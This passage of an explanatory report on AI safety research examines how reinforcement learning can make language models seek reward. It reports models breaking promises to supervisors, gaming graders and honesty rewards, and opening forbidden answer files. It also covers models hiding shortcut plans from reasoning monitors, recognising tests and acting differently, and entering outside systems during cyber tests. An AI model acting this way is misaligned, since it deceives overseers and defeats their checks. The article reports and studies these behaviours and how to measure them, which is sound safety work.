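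Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one RL run that included no safety training. They tested three style choices and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, the users, the leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. Testing both directions of each pairing required 36 trained copies of each version. Averaged over 14 coding evals, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early versions to the late ones. The gap between pairs that did not include the grader changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to any stated preference.

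They then replaced style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could not finish the coding task without that tool. The invented documents described the grader as rewarding either task completion or honesty, and the leadership as wanting the opposite:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
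|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Reading that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues measure the gap in log-odds when they average over many tasks. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of a rate divided by one minus the rate. This prevents the gap from shrinking just because a rate is close to 0% or 100%. In these units, a rise from 50% to 60% counts about as much as a rise from 90% to 93%. The gap in the promise test is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one.

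The method also worked on models whose habits the researchers already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models to reward hack. The training raised the average gap on one style choice from 33 points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 points to 15 in Kimi K2.5, which had learned the hacking less thoroughly. Højmark and colleagues also trained models to please one particular authority, and the method usually identified the right one. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four evals.

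The trend within the o3 run is good evidence that RL can increase reward-seeking, but it comes from one run of a model that OpenAI released in 2025. On two of the four main coding evals, the increase was small and the evidence was mixed. The versions studied also had not been through the safety training that the released versions received.

### How an unrewarded habit spreads

Presumably nobody rewarded o3 for considering its grader, but training can strengthen a habit that merely accompanies success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) showed this with a small model answering multiple-choice sums. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. With four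 options, those training suggestions were at least twice as accurate as a random guess, so following them earned more reward than guessing.

Their formula for the change comes from evolutionary biology, where it is called the Price equation. For a habit that is visible in the answers themselves, it reduces to

change in the habit's frequency = covariance of ω and s

Here ω is an answer's new probability divided by its old one, and s is 1 if the answer shows the habit and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose 40% of answers follow the suggestion, and one training step makes those answers 1.2 times as likely on average. The average of ω × s is then 0.48, the average of ω is always 1, and the average of s is 0.40. The covariance of ω and s is 0.48 − (1 × 0.40) = 0.08, so the habit rises from 40% of answers to 48%. The reward isn't in the formula because it affects the habit only by changing how probable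 each answer is.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a formal framework for these pressures and tests it on several kinds of RL training. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Every environment has its own narrow trick, which the model uses in 1% of its attempts there. The model also has a general habit of working out what the grader checks, which appears in only 0.01% of attempts but succeeds everywhere. Each training step makes a successful habit 5% more common. A narrow trick then needs about 80 steps in its own environment to reach half of all attempts, while the general habit needs about 175 steps in any environments:

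| Environments in training | Total steps for the narrow tricks to reach half | Total steps for the general habit to reach half | Which gets there first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 175 | Narrow trick |
| 2 | 160 | 175 | Narrow tricks |
| 10 | 800 | 175 | General habit |

With ten environments, each narrow trick gets only a tenth of the training, but the general habit gets all of it. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives the same result for habits that start out even rarer, provided the training is varied enough.

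The example assumes that a habit learned in one environment transfers fully to the others, but real habits may not. Varied training also favours honest skill, because careful reading and debugging help in nearly every environment. The habit of studying the grader has an advantage only where the grader rewards something other than good work, so fixing faulty graders matters more as training becomes more varied.

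Good behavior learned in training may also generalize. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial traits. The models' scores improved on dozens of alignment benchmarks, including in areas the training had not covered. This is encouraging, but scores would also rise if the models had only become better at judging what an alignment grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues' method could help distinguish these explanations.

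### Recognising a test

A model's reward-seeking distorts an eval most when the model notices it is being evaluated. Developers have found signs of such awareness in several models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training attempts. In some of these attempts, the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders became more common during training.

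Apollo Research, quoted in thezvi's *Misaligned!*, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned that its current actions could become training data and affect its future behaviour. This happened in only one or two of every thousand attempts, in tests that never mentioned training.

Awareness of a test doesn't always improve a model's score. The late version of o3 kept its promises when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, while Qi and colleagues' model misbehaved when it knew that a grader was present. Each model's behaviour depended on what it thought the grader rewarded, and a model can be wrong about that. OpenAI describes models that correctly recognised an alignment test about dangerous instructions but wrongly concluded that the test rewarded obeying them. A poor result in such a test may overstate the danger in ordinary use, and a good one may understate it. By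 the end of one RL run, the models' reasoning was so hard to follow that in some scenarios OpenAI's researchers couldn't tell whether a model thought it was in training.

Scores on ordinary tasks may not reveal that a model has learned a shortcut. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found in four controlled experiments that models could learn to appear safe only in situations that resembled tests, or to overstate how sure they were of their answers. In some cases, the model's score on ordinary tasks held steady or rose as the shortcut became more common.

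In its September 2026 assessment of the incidents in which Claude entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added evals aimed at the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits. The exercise recreates the conditions that caused the trouble, as OpenAI's eval after the Hugging Face break-in did. A model trained on many graded tasks may also look for loopholes in an eval, and NIST now advises evaluators to plan for this.

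### Measures that stay out of training

If a model learns to satisfy whatever its reward measures, developers need measures that the reward doesn't include. The most useful is often the model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes an explicit plan to take a shortcut.

For *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a model on coding tasks at OpenAI and penalised it when its reasoning showed an intent to reward hack. The model largely stopped stating this intent but kept cheating, so the penalty would have looked like a success to anyone who read only the reasoning. The researchers therefore recommend against strong training pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning.

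Invented numbers show how the incentive works. Suppose that an honest attempt at a hard task passes 40% of the time, a shortcut always passes, and the penalty takes off 0.8 points whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut:

| What the model does | Reward, no penalty | Reward, penalty on the reasoning | Reward, loophole closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
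| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

If training doesn't penalize a model for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning, the model gains nothing by leaving it out, so the reasoning remains a fairly good guide to what the model does. With the penalty, taking the shortcut without mentioning it earns the highest reward. Closing the loophole makes an honest attempt the most rewarded choice, and developers can keep reading the reasoning to check that the fix worked.

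Anthropic tries not to base rewards on models' written reasoning, but its staff found that software configuration errors had caused a fraction of training runs to do so. This was one reason for the April freeze. When Anthropic later added an automatic monitor to its riskier training environments, it adapted the monitor so that training would not give models an incentive to evade it.

A measure can also guide developers without entering the reward. In February 2026, during training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff noticed that the model was addressing notes in its code to "the reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. They went back to a version from three days earlier, changed the environments and resumed training. A single decision like this puts far less optimization pressure on a measure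 than a reward at every step would.

The startup Goodfire takes the opposite approach and puts a measure of the model's internal activity into the reward. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes how Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file of the answers, and told them not to open the file. With ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire then penalised them using a probe, a tiny model that detects patterns of activity associated with a concept such as reward hacking. Goodfire says this sharply reduces cheating, but it has tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of leading ones. The probe is still a proxy, so the method's success depends largely on whether the probe keeps detecting cheating after long training against it.

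There is no general rule for which measures to keep out of the training reward. OpenAI used a sycophancy score in GPT-5's reward and could confirm the improvement with real conversations that it had not used for the reward. A model's written reasoning is less suitable for a reward, because developers use it to look for all kinds of misconduct, including kinds they haven't thought to test for.

### Two evals that count cheating

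By late 2026, several groups were publishing rates of reward hacking for well-known models. CAIS created CheatBench, which measures how often models take shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, tracks reward hacking across 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* and TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*:

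| Developer | CheatBench | Gray Swan's tracker |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | – | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Anthropic | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 4.1% (Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Meta | 39% (Muse Spark 1.3) | – |
| Google | 75% (Gemini) | Double figures (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| SpaceXAI | 78% (Grok) | Double figures (Grok 4.7) |

Anthropic's models cheat less than Google's or SpaceXAI's on both evals, but the measured rates differ between the two. Opus 5.5 is the only model with an exact figure from both, and its rate is nearly three times as high on CheatBench as on the other eval.

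Both figures could be right, because a rate of cheating depends on how many chances to cheat the eval offers and what counts as cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that any report of reward hacking state whether the model could inspect the tests, how many times it ran, how the researchers decided that an attempt was a hack, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. For example, the fixes for some coding benchmarks were on the public web, and looking one up might count as cheating in one eval and good research in another.

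Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" or "Don't look up answers online" can sometimes effectively control models' tendency to cheat. An eval that includes such instructions in its prompts measures whether a model follows them, while one without them measures its default behavior.

An average score also doesn't show where the cheating happens. If each of Gray Swan's 25 scenarios counts equally, a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, the same as a model that cheats in 4% of its attempts at every scenario. The first model's cheating is confined to one scenario, so its developers could probably find and fix the problem, while the second has a weak tendency to cheat everywhere.

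Closely related models can also differ within a single eval. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models with tools and found cheating rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model trained with RL. DeepSeek-V3, from the same family but without that RL training, cheated 0.6% of the time. This suggests that RL can increase cheating, but it is only one pair of models, and *EvalSafetyGap* treats the comparison as suggestive.

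Even the lowest rates would matter in regular use. An agent with 20 chances to cheat each working day would cheat about once every six working days at a rate of 0.8%, and about four times a week at 4.1%. Gray Swan therefore recommends aiming for a rate very close to 0%, according to TechRadar.

Companies can also train against these evals or choose versions that score well on them. A model that has learned to spot a test for cheating could then score close to 0% and still take shortcuts elsewhere. Similarly, the late version of o3 kept its promise when it believed that honesty earned the reward. Records from real sessions, such as Arena's counts of false claims that a task was finished, provide a check that doesn't rely on a staged test.
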